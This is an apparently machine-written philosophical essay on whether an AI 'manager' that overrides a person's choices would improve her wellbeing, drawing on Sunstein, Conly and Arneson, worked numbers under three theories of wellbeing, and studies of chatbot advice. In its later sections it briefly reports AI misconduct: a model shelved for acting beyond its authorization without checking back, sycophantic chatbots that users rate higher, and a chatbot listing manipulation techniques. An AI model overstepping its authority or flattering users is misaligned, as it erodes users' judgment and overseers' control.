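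The conclusion doesn't depend on the first premise, welfarism. If autonomy has no weight and the manager brings more good than harm, people live better under it whether or not anything besides wellbeing matters. We need welfarism only for the further claim that we should put people under the manager. Welfarism could also lead a manager to make Ruth's life worse, because welfarism counts everyone's wellbeing. Sunstein suggests that a choice engine for cars might include the damage from carbon emissions in its rankings. If it steers Ruth to a more expensive car for that reason, it may be right to do so, even though it isn't acting for her good.

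The second premise is stronger than the argument needs, since the manager's other benefits might outweigh autonomy even if autonomy has some weight. So to refute the argument, a defender of autonomy has to claim that autonomy counts for a lot, not just that it is one of the goods.

Two empirical premises remain. The main reason to believe the third premise is that AI systems might come to know more about our choices than we do. According to Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Sunstein has recently argued that liberals in the tradition of Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek defended free choice because they thought the chooser knows best, but that an AI system may know better. It might know which facts Ruth lacks, which biases she has and what she will want next year.

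It is more useful to define a "well-designed" manager by how it was made than by its results. On this definition, a manager is well designed if competent people built it, sincerely tried to make it serve its users, and tested it as well as they could. Such a manager can still fail to make people's lives go better. If a manager counted as well designed only when it made people's lives go better, the answer to this section's question would be yes by definition.

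### One life under three theories

Let's give Ruth an overriding manager and see what each theory of wellbeing implies. The manager turns down extra night shifts, blocks some of her purchases and keeps her evenings free for friends. As a result, her chances of three good things change:

- Staying healthy into old age goes from 40% to 80%.
- Keeping her closest friends goes from 60% to 80%.
- Achieving something important in her work goes from 50% to 60%.

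For a hedonist, health, friends and achievement matter because of the pleasure they bring. If health would bring a person 15 units of pleasure, friends 20 and achievement 10, her expected gain from the manager is 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 11. She also loses 3 units of enjoyment from deciding things herself and 2 units to resentment, so she ends up 6 units better off. She would end up worse off if she lost more than 8 units to resentment.

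A desire theorist asks how strongly she wants health, friends and achievement for their own sake. If the strengths are 10, 15 and 20, the gain from having the manager is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. She also wants, with a strength of 1, not to feel resentful, and the manager frustrates that desire, so the gain falls to 8. If she wants to decide for herself with a strength of *w*, she is better off with the manager only when *w* is less than 8.

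An objective-list theorist counts pleasure and also counts the value that other goods have apart from the pleasure they bring. Suppose health is worth 5 units, friends 15 and achievement 20, and Ruth's gains in them are worth 2, 3 and 2. Those 7 units, added to the hedonist's 6, make a total gain of 13. If losing her autonomy lowers her well-being by 10, she is still 3 units better off, even though autonomy is on the list, but if it lowers it by 15, she is 2 units worse off.

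Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to support all the elements of a flourishing life rather than pick one theory of wellbeing. This is sensible when the theories agree. But suppose Ruth's *w* is 10 and her loss of autonomy also costs 10 on the objective list. Then the manager makes her 6 units better off according to the hedonist, 2 worse off according to the desire theorist and 3 better off according to the objective-list theorist. The manager can't satisfy all three, because it must either override her or leave her alone. Laukkonen and colleagues would let Ruth choose what the system aims at, which avoids the problem for an adviser or a delegate. But a manager that overrides her has to side with some theory whenever she disagrees with the manager.

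So far we have compared the manager only with leaving Ruth on her own, but she could instead have an adviser that knows everything the manager knows. Suppose she follows its advice half the time and gets half of each improvement, with no resentment and no loss of control. The hedonist then counts a gain of 5.5, the desire theorist 4.5 and the objective-list theorist 3.5 + 5.5 = 9.

| Theory | Manager's gain, before subtracting autonomy | Adviser's gain | Manager beats no help if | Manager beats the adviser if |
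|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 6 | 5.5 | it gains her anything | it does, by 0.5 |
| Desire satisfaction | 8 | 4.5 | *w* is below 8 | *w* is below 3.5 |
| Objective list | 13 | 9 | autonomy is worth less than 13 | autonomy is worth less than 4 |

If Ruth can have an adviser instead, autonomy needs far less weight to justify rejecting the manager. Even the hedonist prefers the adviser if Ruth follows more than about 55% of its advice, because the adviser then provides more than 6 of the 11 units, while the manager provides 6.

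The manager may also reduce the value of the other goods. Something Ruth achieves by following orders might count for only half as much as an achievement of her own. The expected value of her achievement would then be 0.6 × 10 = 6 under the manager, compared with 0.5 × 20 = 10 on her own. She would lose 4 units instead of gaining 2, so the manager's total gain on the objective list would fall from 13 to 7. That is less than the adviser's 9, even if autonomy has no weight of its own.

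The manager would look better with other numbers. If Ruth ignored nine tenths of her adviser's advice, the hedonist would find the adviser nearly useless and want something stronger. But the people who reject most of the good advice they get, and so have the most to gain from a manager, are also likely to resent one more than most. Many of them reject good advice because they want to decide for themselves.

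### Why treating people separately matters

Sunstein's case for choice engines starts from the failures of measures that treat everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than the people who need help. Some people would pay not to receive reports about their energy use. In one large sample, the average person would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. Each of these measures could change average behavior as intended and still make people worse off overall.

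A system that knew each person could do better. In the town with 100 smokers, the ban gained only 240 units, because the contented smokers' loss of 160 offset part of the others' gain of 400. A manager that could tell the two groups apart would leave the contented smokers alone and gain the full 400. It wouldn't have to be perfect, either. If it misjudged a proportion *e* of the people in each group, the gain would be 400 − 560*e*, which is more than 240 as long as *e* is below about 29%. (This leaves out resentment in both cases.)

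An AI can tailor its guidance to each person without coercing them. Sunstein imagines a car that costs $800 more than the alternative and saves $8,000 in fuel over ten years. A choice engine could label it "Best For You" and still show the buyer the other cars. It could also give her either a few simple facts or all the details, depending on what it predicts she would choose if she were informed and unbiased.

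Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that engines like these can preserve autonomy and respect people's dignity while correcting their mistakes. Yet he doesn't rule out coercion in principle. In *Brave New World?* he calls the case for freedom of choice "only a presumption", which strong evidence about welfare could overcome, and in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* he says that people who favor nudges might accept bans if the evidence was very strong. So his main objection to a manager that overrides people's choices would be that people differ and often have good reasons for rejecting a recommendation. This objection would weaken as AI systems got better at understanding those reasons.

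### What Conly would have to accept

Conly's argument is about laws, and she gives reasons for limiting it to them. Without those reasons, it might also support an AI manager. If poor reasoning justifies a law against cigarettes, it might also justify a system that stops Ruth's bad decisions one at a time.

Conly argues that everyone makes the same errors, so these errors give no group the right to rule. That argument applies to a committee of experts, but it wouldn't apply to an AI manager that didn't make the errors. Sunstein points out that AI doesn't have to suffer from present bias, the tendency to care too much about the short term, though he adds that it might. Conly also thinks legislators can judge a temptation better than the people facing it, because legislators don't want the cigarette at that moment, and an AI system never does.

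Conly also requires a democratically elected government. It isn't clear how much this condition depends on her point about shared errors. If that point were the only reason for democracy, a manager with better judgment would remove the need for it. But she also relies on voters to replace bad legislators and change bad laws. That reason would still apply to an AI manager, because a system can reason without error and still pursue the wrong goal.

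A legislature could try to satisfy the democratic condition by voting to set up the manager. Citizens would then control the manager's general powers, but not how it used them. When New York banned trans fats, everyone could read the rule and argue about it. But if the manager turned down a job on Ruth's behalf, nobody outside her home would know, and voters would have had no chance to object.

Conly's third condition, that benefits must exceed costs, is less of an obstacle. She would leave marriages and careers alone because nobody can predict which ones will succeed. If an AI system could predict this, she would have to rely instead on the psychological costs, which she takes seriously. She discusses the worry that many rules, each helpful, could together make people feel they had lost control of their lives. She also considers the worry that people might welcome control only because they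 could no longer tell what they wanted.

She answers that a cost–benefit analysis includes people's feelings about the rules. This works for people who resent feeling controlled, but less well for those who can no longer tell what they want, because they may report no distress. A manager that ran most of Ruth's life could leave her unable to tell what she wants, and an analysis based only on her feelings would count that as a success.

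Conly's means paternalism also limits what the manager could aim at. It could keep Ruth healthy if she wanted health, but it couldn't push her toward friendship or achievement merely because they were on an objective list of goods. Conly's argument commits her to accepting some narrow, publicly authorized AI paternalism if it passes her tests, but not to accepting a manager for everything. A government might, for example, let a system set each worker's compulsory savings rate, which would avoid choosing one rate for people with very different debts and families.

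### What Arneson would have to accept

Arneson has less room to object in principle. Edmundson quotes him as concluding that "there is no successful case against hard paternalism to be made." Arneson can't say that an AI system must never override Ruth's informed and voluntary choices, so he has to consider how overriding them would affect her.

Two of his practical worries are much weaker when the treatment is private and individual. In the earlier example of good and bad choosers, the blunt rule scored 4, and publicly exempting the good choosers lowered the score to 2 because it shamed the bad chooser. If a private system restricts only the bad chooser and nobody else finds out, the bad chooser keeps the full gain of 5 units, which counts double, and the others lose nothing, so the score rises to 10.

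Ruth may still feel some shame, since she would notice that her manager kept refusing her requests and might learn that her sister's manager rarely refused anything. Voigt's concern about equal standing doesn't depend on how either of them feels, so privacy doesn't resolve it. Arneson's other worry, about corrupt or careless officials, would apply to whoever builds and controls the manager.

Treating people individually doesn't weaken his strongest reason for restraint, which is the place of autonomy in a good life. That reason may apply more strongly to a manager than to any ordinary law. A law against one dangerous option leaves Ruth in charge of nearly everything else, while a manager that decides where she works, what she eats and whom she sees leaves her little to decide. If a life spent under other people's orders can't be good, it is hard to see why a life under a computer's orders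 would be.

How often the system intervenes therefore matters more to Arneson than whether it is an AI. A system that overrode people only in cases like Tom's, the young man ready to throw his life away out of disappointment, might interfere with most people once or never. It would take little autonomy from them and could save some of them decades of life. Arneson's reasoning supports such a system, provided it seldom made mistakes. It gives much less support to one that corrects Ruth every day, since her losses of autonomy would add up while each further correction helped her less. Because Arneson never says how much autonomy is worth, we can't work out how much intervention his reasoning would support.

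### Knowing what is good for her

A manager can be wrong about what is good for Ruth even if everyone who built it meant well. Laukkonen and colleagues stress that people often misjudge what will make them better off, that cultures revise their values, and that the science of wellbeing is still changing. They recommend that AI systems show their uncertainty and set out trade-offs, because people come to treat a system that always seems certain as an authority. Sunstein adds that a choice engine may be too coarse. If it has only Ruth's age and income, its advice will be little better than a rule for everyone her age.

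Even when the facts are available, they may not show whether someone is making a mistake. Sunstein uses cars as an example, and cites a study in which Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues found that buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as if it were worth only 16 to 39 cents, which suggests serious present bias. But other researchers found that people chose the same cars after learning a great deal about fuel economy, and that buyers respond to changes in gas prices. Perhaps many buyers care more about size or performance. If economists with data on many purchases can't settle this, a manager should be cautious about diagnosing a bias in one woman who wants a big car.

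If Ruth's interests change over time, it is also unclear whether the manager should serve her present or her future self. Sunstein assumes that a rational person should add up her wellbeing over her whole life, discounting later wellbeing somewhat because she may die and because money can earn interest. He recognizes that someone might think of herself in thirty years as almost another person. If Ruth thinks this way, a manager that makes her save relies on a disputed philosophical view as well as on better information.

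Such a system would also be hard to train. Anderson and colleagues point out that the effects of advice on wellbeing appear late and are hard to observe, so companies train models on quicker signals, such as which reply people prefer. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone she likes. Each comforting answer seems fine by itself, but weeks of them may keep her from facing the truth, and testing replies one at a time won't detect this.

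They suggest several better signals. Developers could check whether a reply has features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as encouraging the user to see another person's point of view. Developers could also train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out for her. The most direct but most expensive method is to contact her weeks later and favor the kinds of conversation that led to less regret.

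A manager for Ruth's whole life would need much longer follow-up. It might not be clear until she was seventy whether a decision made at thirty-five was wise, and by then the manager would have made thousands of others. To estimate which ones mattered, it would have to compare her with other people, who may differ from her in the respects that make the decision hard.

*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) describes the resulting error as a divergence, *D* = *U* − *W*, where *U* is what an AI delegate tries to maximize and *W* is the person's actual welfare, measured on the same scale. Suppose staying on her ward would give Ruth 9 units of welfare and moving to a clinic would give her 6, but the manager scores them at 10 and 12. The divergence is 1 for the ward and 6 for the clinic. The manager sends her to the clinic because it has the higher score, and she loses 3 units of welfare.

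The danger comes from the difference between the two errors. If the manager had scored both jobs 5 units too high, it would still have put Ruth on the ward. Even large mistakes about her welfare can be harmless if they affect every option equally. But mistakes are likely to favor options whose benefits are easy to measure. A manager can count Ruth's hours of sleep and the money in her account, but it may be unable to measure how much her colleagues on the ward mean to her.

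The manager might also ask another AI agent to find the job. Perrier's divergence for that agent then equals the manager's divergence plus whatever the second agent adds. The second error may cancel the first or make it worse. Either way, Ruth will find it harder to learn why she ended up at the clinic.

### Changing her instead of her life

An AI manager can raise its score by satisfying Ruth's preferences or by changing them to match what it provides. It can change them even if nobody intends it to. For example, if developers reward a system for reducing regret, it can succeed by helping her choose well or by making her less aware of what she missed.

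The manager could then have the same effect as the billionaire's drug. If it gradually lowered Ruth's *w* from 10 to 1, perhaps by making each decision she took herself a little more tiring, her loss of 2 units in the worked case would become an apparent gain of 7. Perrier rejects this way of counting. He argues that satisfying a desire someone induced in a person is worth less to her than satisfying one she formed herself.

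A hedonist can be concerned without agreeing with Perrier. A manager does best when Ruth's desires are easy to measure and satisfy, but those desires may not bring her the most pleasure. She might come to want eight hours of sleep and a tidy budget, and lose interest in the friends whose visits were the best part of her week. She would then enjoy her life less, even though the manager's measurements had improved.

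Forbidding the manager to influence Ruth's desires wouldn't avoid the problem, because good teachers and friends change what people want, and any good coach would too. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a system should give its reasons when it pushes back and let the user switch to another role. This protects Ruth from some hidden influence, because she can ask why it is pushing her to change and then refuse. It protects her less from a manager that overrides her, because such a manager doesn't need her agreement. Anderson and colleagues also admit that even an opt-in system can steer people through its defaults, its labels and how it presents options.

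### Losing the ability to judge

People may get worse at making decisions if someone else makes them all. Conly discusses a similar complaint about paternalistic laws and predicts the opposite. She follows Aristotle in thinking that people get better at making good decisions by making them, even when others guide them.

This reply is reasonable for laws, which leave most decisions to us. Someone who has to save for retirement still decides how to spend the rest of her pay. Aristotle's point also supports an adviser that explains its advice, because Ruth would practice making the decision with it. But if a manager makes the decision for her, she doesn't get that practice.

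A hedonist could answer that lost skills don't matter if Ruth never needs them. That would be right if the manager were certain to last as long as she did, but a company might go bankrupt, raise its prices or replace the system with a worse one. Suppose that, compared with never having the manager, Ruth is 6 units better off if it lasts for the rest of her life and 9 units worse off if it fails after she has lost the habit of deciding. Her expected gain is zero if the chance of failure is 40%, and negative if the chance is higher. The retirement-home residents who lost their student visitors may have been harmed in a similar way.

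She would also need good judgment to notice the manager's mistakes. Anderson and colleagues propose that a system should watch for signs that a user has come to depend on it for ordinary decisions. It could then slow down, point out the pattern and ask if the user wants it to play a different role. It would be odd to build this into a manager whose purpose is to make ordinary decisions for people.

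### One mistake, a million times over

Suppose a million people choose their own pension funds and 5% of them, for many different reasons, choose a bad one. That leaves 50,000 people in bad funds. Now suppose a single AI manager chooses for all of them, with a 1% chance of putting everyone in a bad fund. The expected number of people in a bad fund falls to 10,000, so a welfarist who looks only at the average will prefer the manager.

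But the manager's mistake would be far harder to put right. When 5% of people choose badly, most of them have relatives or neighbors with money who can help, and some will notice that other people's savings are growing faster and move their own. If everyone is in the bad fund, nobody can help and there is nothing to compare it with, so each person could lose much more. If someone in a bad fund loses 2 units when others chose better and 12 when everyone is in it, people choosing for themselves lose 100,000 units in total, while the expected total loss under the manager is 120,000.

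Personal recommendations don't necessarily solve the problem, because a manager could choose a different fund for each person and still underestimate the same risk in all of them. Sunstein warns that AI systems may share human biases or have new ones that nobody has identified. A mistake about values could be even harder to detect, because everybody's manager might neglect the same part of a good life.

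Laukkonen and colleagues call it a "chokepoint" when the models everyone uses share a single set of values. They cite research that found leading language models differ much less in their values than human populations do. They want many institutions and communities to adapt these systems to their own values. This would make it less likely that everyone is subject to the same mistake, and people could learn from the differences, although some communities would probably end up with worse managers than others.

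### Whom does it work for?

The company or government that owns the manager may want something other than Ruth's good. Sunstein's choice engine for pensions could put employees into plans with high fees, and its information about their biases would make the employees easier to exploit. He illustrated this in 2024 by asking ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car. It gave him ten techniques, such as showing customers an even more expensive car first, along with some remarks about ethics.

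An AI manager's owner can harm people without intending to exploit them. Anderson and colleagues point out that companies that charge by use, or set targets for keeping users, have a reason to prolong conversations even when users would be better off talking less. Similarly, a manager might find new parts of Ruth's life to manage because its owner earns more when it does more.

Anderson and colleagues would require companies that advertise a wellbeing mode to disclose what it optimizes for and how they evaluate it. They also want companies to repeat the evaluations after each major update, in case the new version flatters people more. Sunstein wants governments to adapt consumer protection law to AI. Both proposals would make abuse easier to detect. But Ruth's simplest protection is being able to ignore or dismiss the system, because its bad advice can do only limited harm once she stops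 listening.

These dangers give even a strict hedonist a reason to let Ruth leave. A manager that seems good might be bad, and being able to dismiss it would limit her loss. Suppose a manager has a 90% chance of giving her 6 units and a 10% chance of making her lose 60. Its expected value is 5.4 − 6 = −0.6, so she shouldn't accept it if she can't leave. If she could dismiss a bad one after losing 10 units, the expected value would rise to 5.4 − 1 = 4.4.

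This assumes that she would keep a good manager and dismiss a bad one. But she might dismiss a good one on the evening it refused to let her buy cigarettes, and keep a bad one because it flattered her. A week's notice period would help with the first mistake, because a passing temptation wouldn't be enough to end the arrangement, but she could still remove a manager she wanted gone after seven days. The second mistake would be harder to correct, because she would need to notice that something was wrong, and she might have to hear it from a friend who wasn't managed by the same system.

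## What has AI guidance done for people so far?

Nobody has run a trial of an AI manager that overrides people. The closest evidence comes from people who asked a chatbot for advice and told researchers what they did with it. It bears on two premises of the argument for such a manager: that an AI system would get people more of what is good for them, and that this benefit would outweigh the harm from its side effects.

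### A trial of personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. In July 2025 the researchers recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the British population, to talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular AI models. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), and the researchers then randomly assigned people to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a personal problem with versions of the chatbot that differed in how cautious they were, how specific their advice was and whether they had personal information about the user. The control group talked about hobbies.

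About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, which had discussed hobbies, 59.5% said the same. People didn't become noticeably more careful when more was at stake. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on things like mood, anxiety, sleep and social life into a single wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the control group, perhaps because problems are less cheerful to talk about than subjects like fishing. By the follow-up, this difference had disappeared. People who had discussed a problem were also no more likely than the control group to say that the advice had made them feel better.

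People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but this was just as true in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies. People who were ready to change something may have been more likely both to take advice and to feel better, or some participants may have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether AI advice is better than a friend's advice or no advice. Three weeks is also a short time. If a chatbot had persuaded Ruth to retrain, she might have filled in an application form by then, and if it had persuaded her to save more, she would have felt only the loss of spending money. The result is good evidence that one conversation about a problem doesn't quickly make people happier than a conversation about hobbies, but weak evidence about how well their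 lives will go.

The trial also used a second AI model to check every reply and replace any that looked harmful, a safeguard that ordinary chatbots may lack. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. That is reassuringly few, though the participants weren't in crisis and each had only one conversation.

In Ruth's worked example, the hedonist preferred an adviser to an overriding manager once she followed more than about 55% of its advice. The 75.6% figure seems to favor the adviser, but it is the share of people who said they followed advice, not the share of advice they followed. Someone who took one suggestion out of six could presumably be counted among them. Still, if most people act on a chatbot's advice after 20 minutes with it, giving them advice that does them good may be harder than getting them to follow it.

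### Better results on the same day

Shorter studies tend to report more favorable results. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) compared people who discussed emotional topics with a chatbot to people who wrote about the same topics in a journal, and found that talking to the chatbot raised happiness at the time. Luettgau and colleagues also saw a lift in people who had talked about hobbies, but it had faded by the follow-up.

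*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults a chatbot to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some got a chatbot with minimal instructions, and others got one of two versions that took them through the preparation step by step. People who used the step-by-step versions were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. Independent clinicians also rated those conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient. But participants answered the survey right after the conversation, before their appointment, so their answers can't show whether their confidence was justified.

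In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked answers from language models above the most popular answers on Reddit, including on effectiveness and warmth. This is evidence that the advice is good by expert standards, but it doesn't show that people who take it end up better off.

A manager is supposed to do better than a general rule because it has information about each person. Luettgau and colleagues found some support for this. When the chatbot had personal information, 77.7% of people followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it had none. Their wellbeing at the follow-up was also slightly higher than that of people whose chatbot lacked this information, but no higher than the control group's.

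Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied personal information over a longer period. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in, and a third started afresh each day. Repeated use had more effect than personal information on how competent and useful people found the chatbot and how close they felt to it. This should worry anyone who expects people to trust a manager only as far as it understands them. Ruth might rely nearly as much on a system that doesn't know her well as on one that does, simply because she talks to it every evening.

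### Handing over judgments and decisions

Trials can't show how often people let an AI system run part of their lives when no researcher has asked them to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for examples in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic at the time.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what she did next, so they mostly rated the *potential* for each of these problems, from none to severe. The severe cases look like this:

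- The assistant confirms a delusion, for instance about a government plot, or makes up information.
- The user systematically hands over moral judgments and says she trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance.
- The user hands over many decisions and actions in different parts of her life.

On the last of these scales, it would be mild to ask whether to send a message right now, and moderate to regularly ask "what should I do" about significant decisions.

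AI models did the rating, which kept the conversations private. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose measure of agreement, because there are only four levels, and a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, had severe potential in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. But if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% of them is 76,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where a manager would do much of its work, had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

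Some users had an AI assistant write every message to a romantic partner and tell them how many hours to wait before sending each one. Others asked it whether to shower or eat first. Most of the people who handed over decisions had asked the assistant to decide for them, and it usually did.

Users seemed to like these conversations. Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Ratings were much lower when there were signs that a user had actually acted against her values, such as sending a message the assistant wrote and then complaining that "it wasn't me". But the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret, so the low ratings aren't surprising. When users seemed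 to have adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average, and most of these users showed no regret.

Nobody contacted these users weeks later. A woman who regretted a breakup message only after closing the chat would count as satisfied, as would one who was still glad she had sent it. The ratings therefore don't measure how often people later regret what they handed over, and a developer can't rely on immediate approval to find out. This supports Anderson and colleagues' worry about training on quick signals.

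Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which replies people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited an assistant to take over, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose among them. The replies it chose were about as likely to take over as replies picked at random, so this preference model neither favored nor penalized taking over.

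The study's definition of disempowerment already assumes that authentic values matter, much as Ryff's questionnaire counts autonomy as part of wellbeing. Defenders of autonomy therefore can't cite the study on its own as proof that handing over decisions is bad for people. A hedonist would instead ask how the users' lives felt afterwards. Sharma and colleagues also say that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself, and that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Such a desire would fit the experiments in which about a quarter of people gave up money to avoid choosing.

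### Flattery

People may also like an adviser because it agrees with them. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments on this with about 1,600 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

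Suppose Ruth is furious with her sister for taking her bank card. A flattering chatbot tells her she has every right to be, and she doesn't call her sister back. If she is right, the chatbot's agreement has done her no harm. But it would have agreed even if she were wrong, so she can't use its agreement to judge whether she is right. The experiments measured what people intended to do, and some of them may have apologized the next day. But Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lujain Ibrahim and others in which longer exposure to flattering advice affected people's satisfaction with their social lives.

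Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that had flattered them. This needs confirming, because the effect appeared only after they split up a broader measure of flattery and excessive agreement, which itself had no clear effect. If the finding holds up, the advice people follow most readily may partly be advice that pleases them, and a system that measured its success by how often Ruth followed its advice would learn to please her.

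### Losing skills

Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill doesn't always disempower people. Most people can no longer navigate by the stars, but GPS gets them where they want to go. In their view, the loss matters when people needed the skill to see the world accurately, work out what they value, or act on those values.

The best experiments on skill concern schoolwork. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published one with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some practiced math with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, and the hinting version by 127%. But when all the students took an exam without AI, those who had practiced with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes.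 Those who had used the hinting version did about as well as the books-and-notes group. The students with the ordinary chatbot didn't realize they had learned less.

Those students failed to gain a skill, but a study of colonoscopies in Poland, also published in 2025, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, provides evidence that people can lose skills they already have. Before four clinics introduced an AI system that spots precancerous growths, experienced doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations. Afterward, doctors found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the system. The study compared two periods and wasn't a randomized trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

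Neither study tested whether people get worse at running their own lives, and choosing a career is not much like solving an equation. But the Turkish result fits the suggestion that an adviser can preserve Ruth's judgment if she still has to do part of the work. It also suggests that if she does none of the work, she may not notice her judgment getting worse.

### What developers tell their assistants to do

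OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for their assistants that lean toward letting people decide. OpenAI writes in the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025) that "we aim to maximize users' autonomy" as far as this is safe and feasible. It lets users override as many of its instructions as possible, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". Other rules are fixed, and most are prohibitions. For example, an assistant should not give someone instructions for harming herself, however clearly she asks.

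OpenAI has since revised these rules. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update on how assistants should relate to teenagers and what they should do when a user relies on a false or unsupported premise. Many of the distorted beliefs in Sharma's study began with such a premise. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists another update in October.

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Under it, Claude should care about a user's long-term flourishing as well as what she wants at the moment, and avoid encouraging reliance she wouldn't endorse on reflection. If she wants help with something legal that endangers only her, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favor her autonomy.

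These rules don't commit either company to the view that autonomy is good in itself, since a hedonist who thought that assistants often misjudge people's interests could write the same ones. The rules also govern what an assistant will help with, and refusing to help Ruth is different from stopping her, because she can still look for help elsewhere. Refusing is more like what the wife does when she hides her own sleeping pills from her husband.

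Assistants don't always follow the rules, either. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect its *Model Spec*. In September 2026 it shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model tended to do more than it was authorized to do without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

### Why an ideal manager is a different case

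Today's assistants mostly advise, and when they act for people, they usually leave them the final decision. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, describes a November 2026 feature that lets an AI agent shop for a user and pay with her card. Before it pays, she reviews the seller, the items and the total, and approves the purchase with her face or fingerprint. The agent is therefore a delegate with a narrow job. An overriding manager would refuse a purchase she wanted, and none of these studies measured how people feel about that. Their participants had all chosen to talk to a chatbot, so the studies provide very little evidence of how much resentment a manager would cause.

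The studies are also far too short to test the case for the manager, which depends on Ruth's health, friendships and savings over decades. They followed people for an afternoon, five days or three weeks. A small benefit that built up each year would not show up in any of them, and neither would a gradual loss of judgment.

Finally, the systems change faster than researchers can study them. Luettgau and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and by July 2026 OpenAI was rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model may give better advice, so disappointing results from 2025 don't show that AI advice will always disappoint. But rapid change is also a problem for the manager. If its developers replace it every few months, they can never test the current version for long enough to see how its decisions turn out.

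Some of the findings may also hold for future models, because they are mainly about people. Users will probably keep liking an assistant that agrees with them, and a more capable one trained to win their approval could become better at flattering them. This is a reason to expect that being more intelligent than today's assistants won't be enough to make a manager serve people well.

Defenders of the manager can fairly reply that an ideal one would have none of these faults, but then they can't count the successes of today's assistants in its favor either. If we assume that the manager gives Ruth better health, closer friends and a more enjoyable life, we can't learn from trials of chatbots whether she has still lost something.

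## What would be lost if the AI manager succeeded?

Suppose the manager does everything its supporters hope for. Ruth is healthier, has closer friends, achieves more at work and enjoys her life more than she would if she ran it herself. The system never breaks down, and nobody uses it to exploit her. A defender of autonomy can still say that her life lacks something that would have made it better, or that the people who put her under the manager wronged her even if they made her life better.

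### Two lives alike in every other good

We can test whether autonomy is itself part of wellbeing by comparing two lives Ruth could have, each with the same amount of every other good. In both, she works as a nurse for thirty years, marries the same man and retires with the same savings. In one life she makes these decisions herself, and in the other the manager makes them.

Most defenders of autonomy think the first life is better for her. Enoch's *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* assumes that an autonomous life is better, other things being equal. In another paper, he says it is better "precisely for being autonomous", so he doesn't just mean that autonomy has good effects.

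In *Autonomy and Options*, Steven Wall describes a life much like the managed one. He imagines someone who has hardly any options but leads exactly the life she wants. She has that life because she would choose it if she could, and if she wanted a different one, she would get that instead. But she controls none of this. Wall suggests that if we find her life deficient, we must think that living on one's own terms takes more than being satisfied with how one lives.

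Enoch and Wall both assume that autonomy is part of wellbeing, without arguing for it, because they are mainly writing about other things. So a skeptic needs reasons from someone else.

### Why self-direction might be good in itself

Mill gave the most famous reason in *On Liberty* (1859). If a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, he wrote, that person's own way of laying out his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it isn't the best in itself. He also compared lives to coats and boots, which fit a man only if they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from. An AI manager would be excellent at fitting a life to Ruth, so this comparison gives her no reason to refuse one. The remark about a person's own mode does give her a reason, but it is hard to say what supports it. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*,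 agrees with Mill that individuality is valuable for its own sake, but admits that we soon run out of explanations, beyond saying that something about human nature makes it so.

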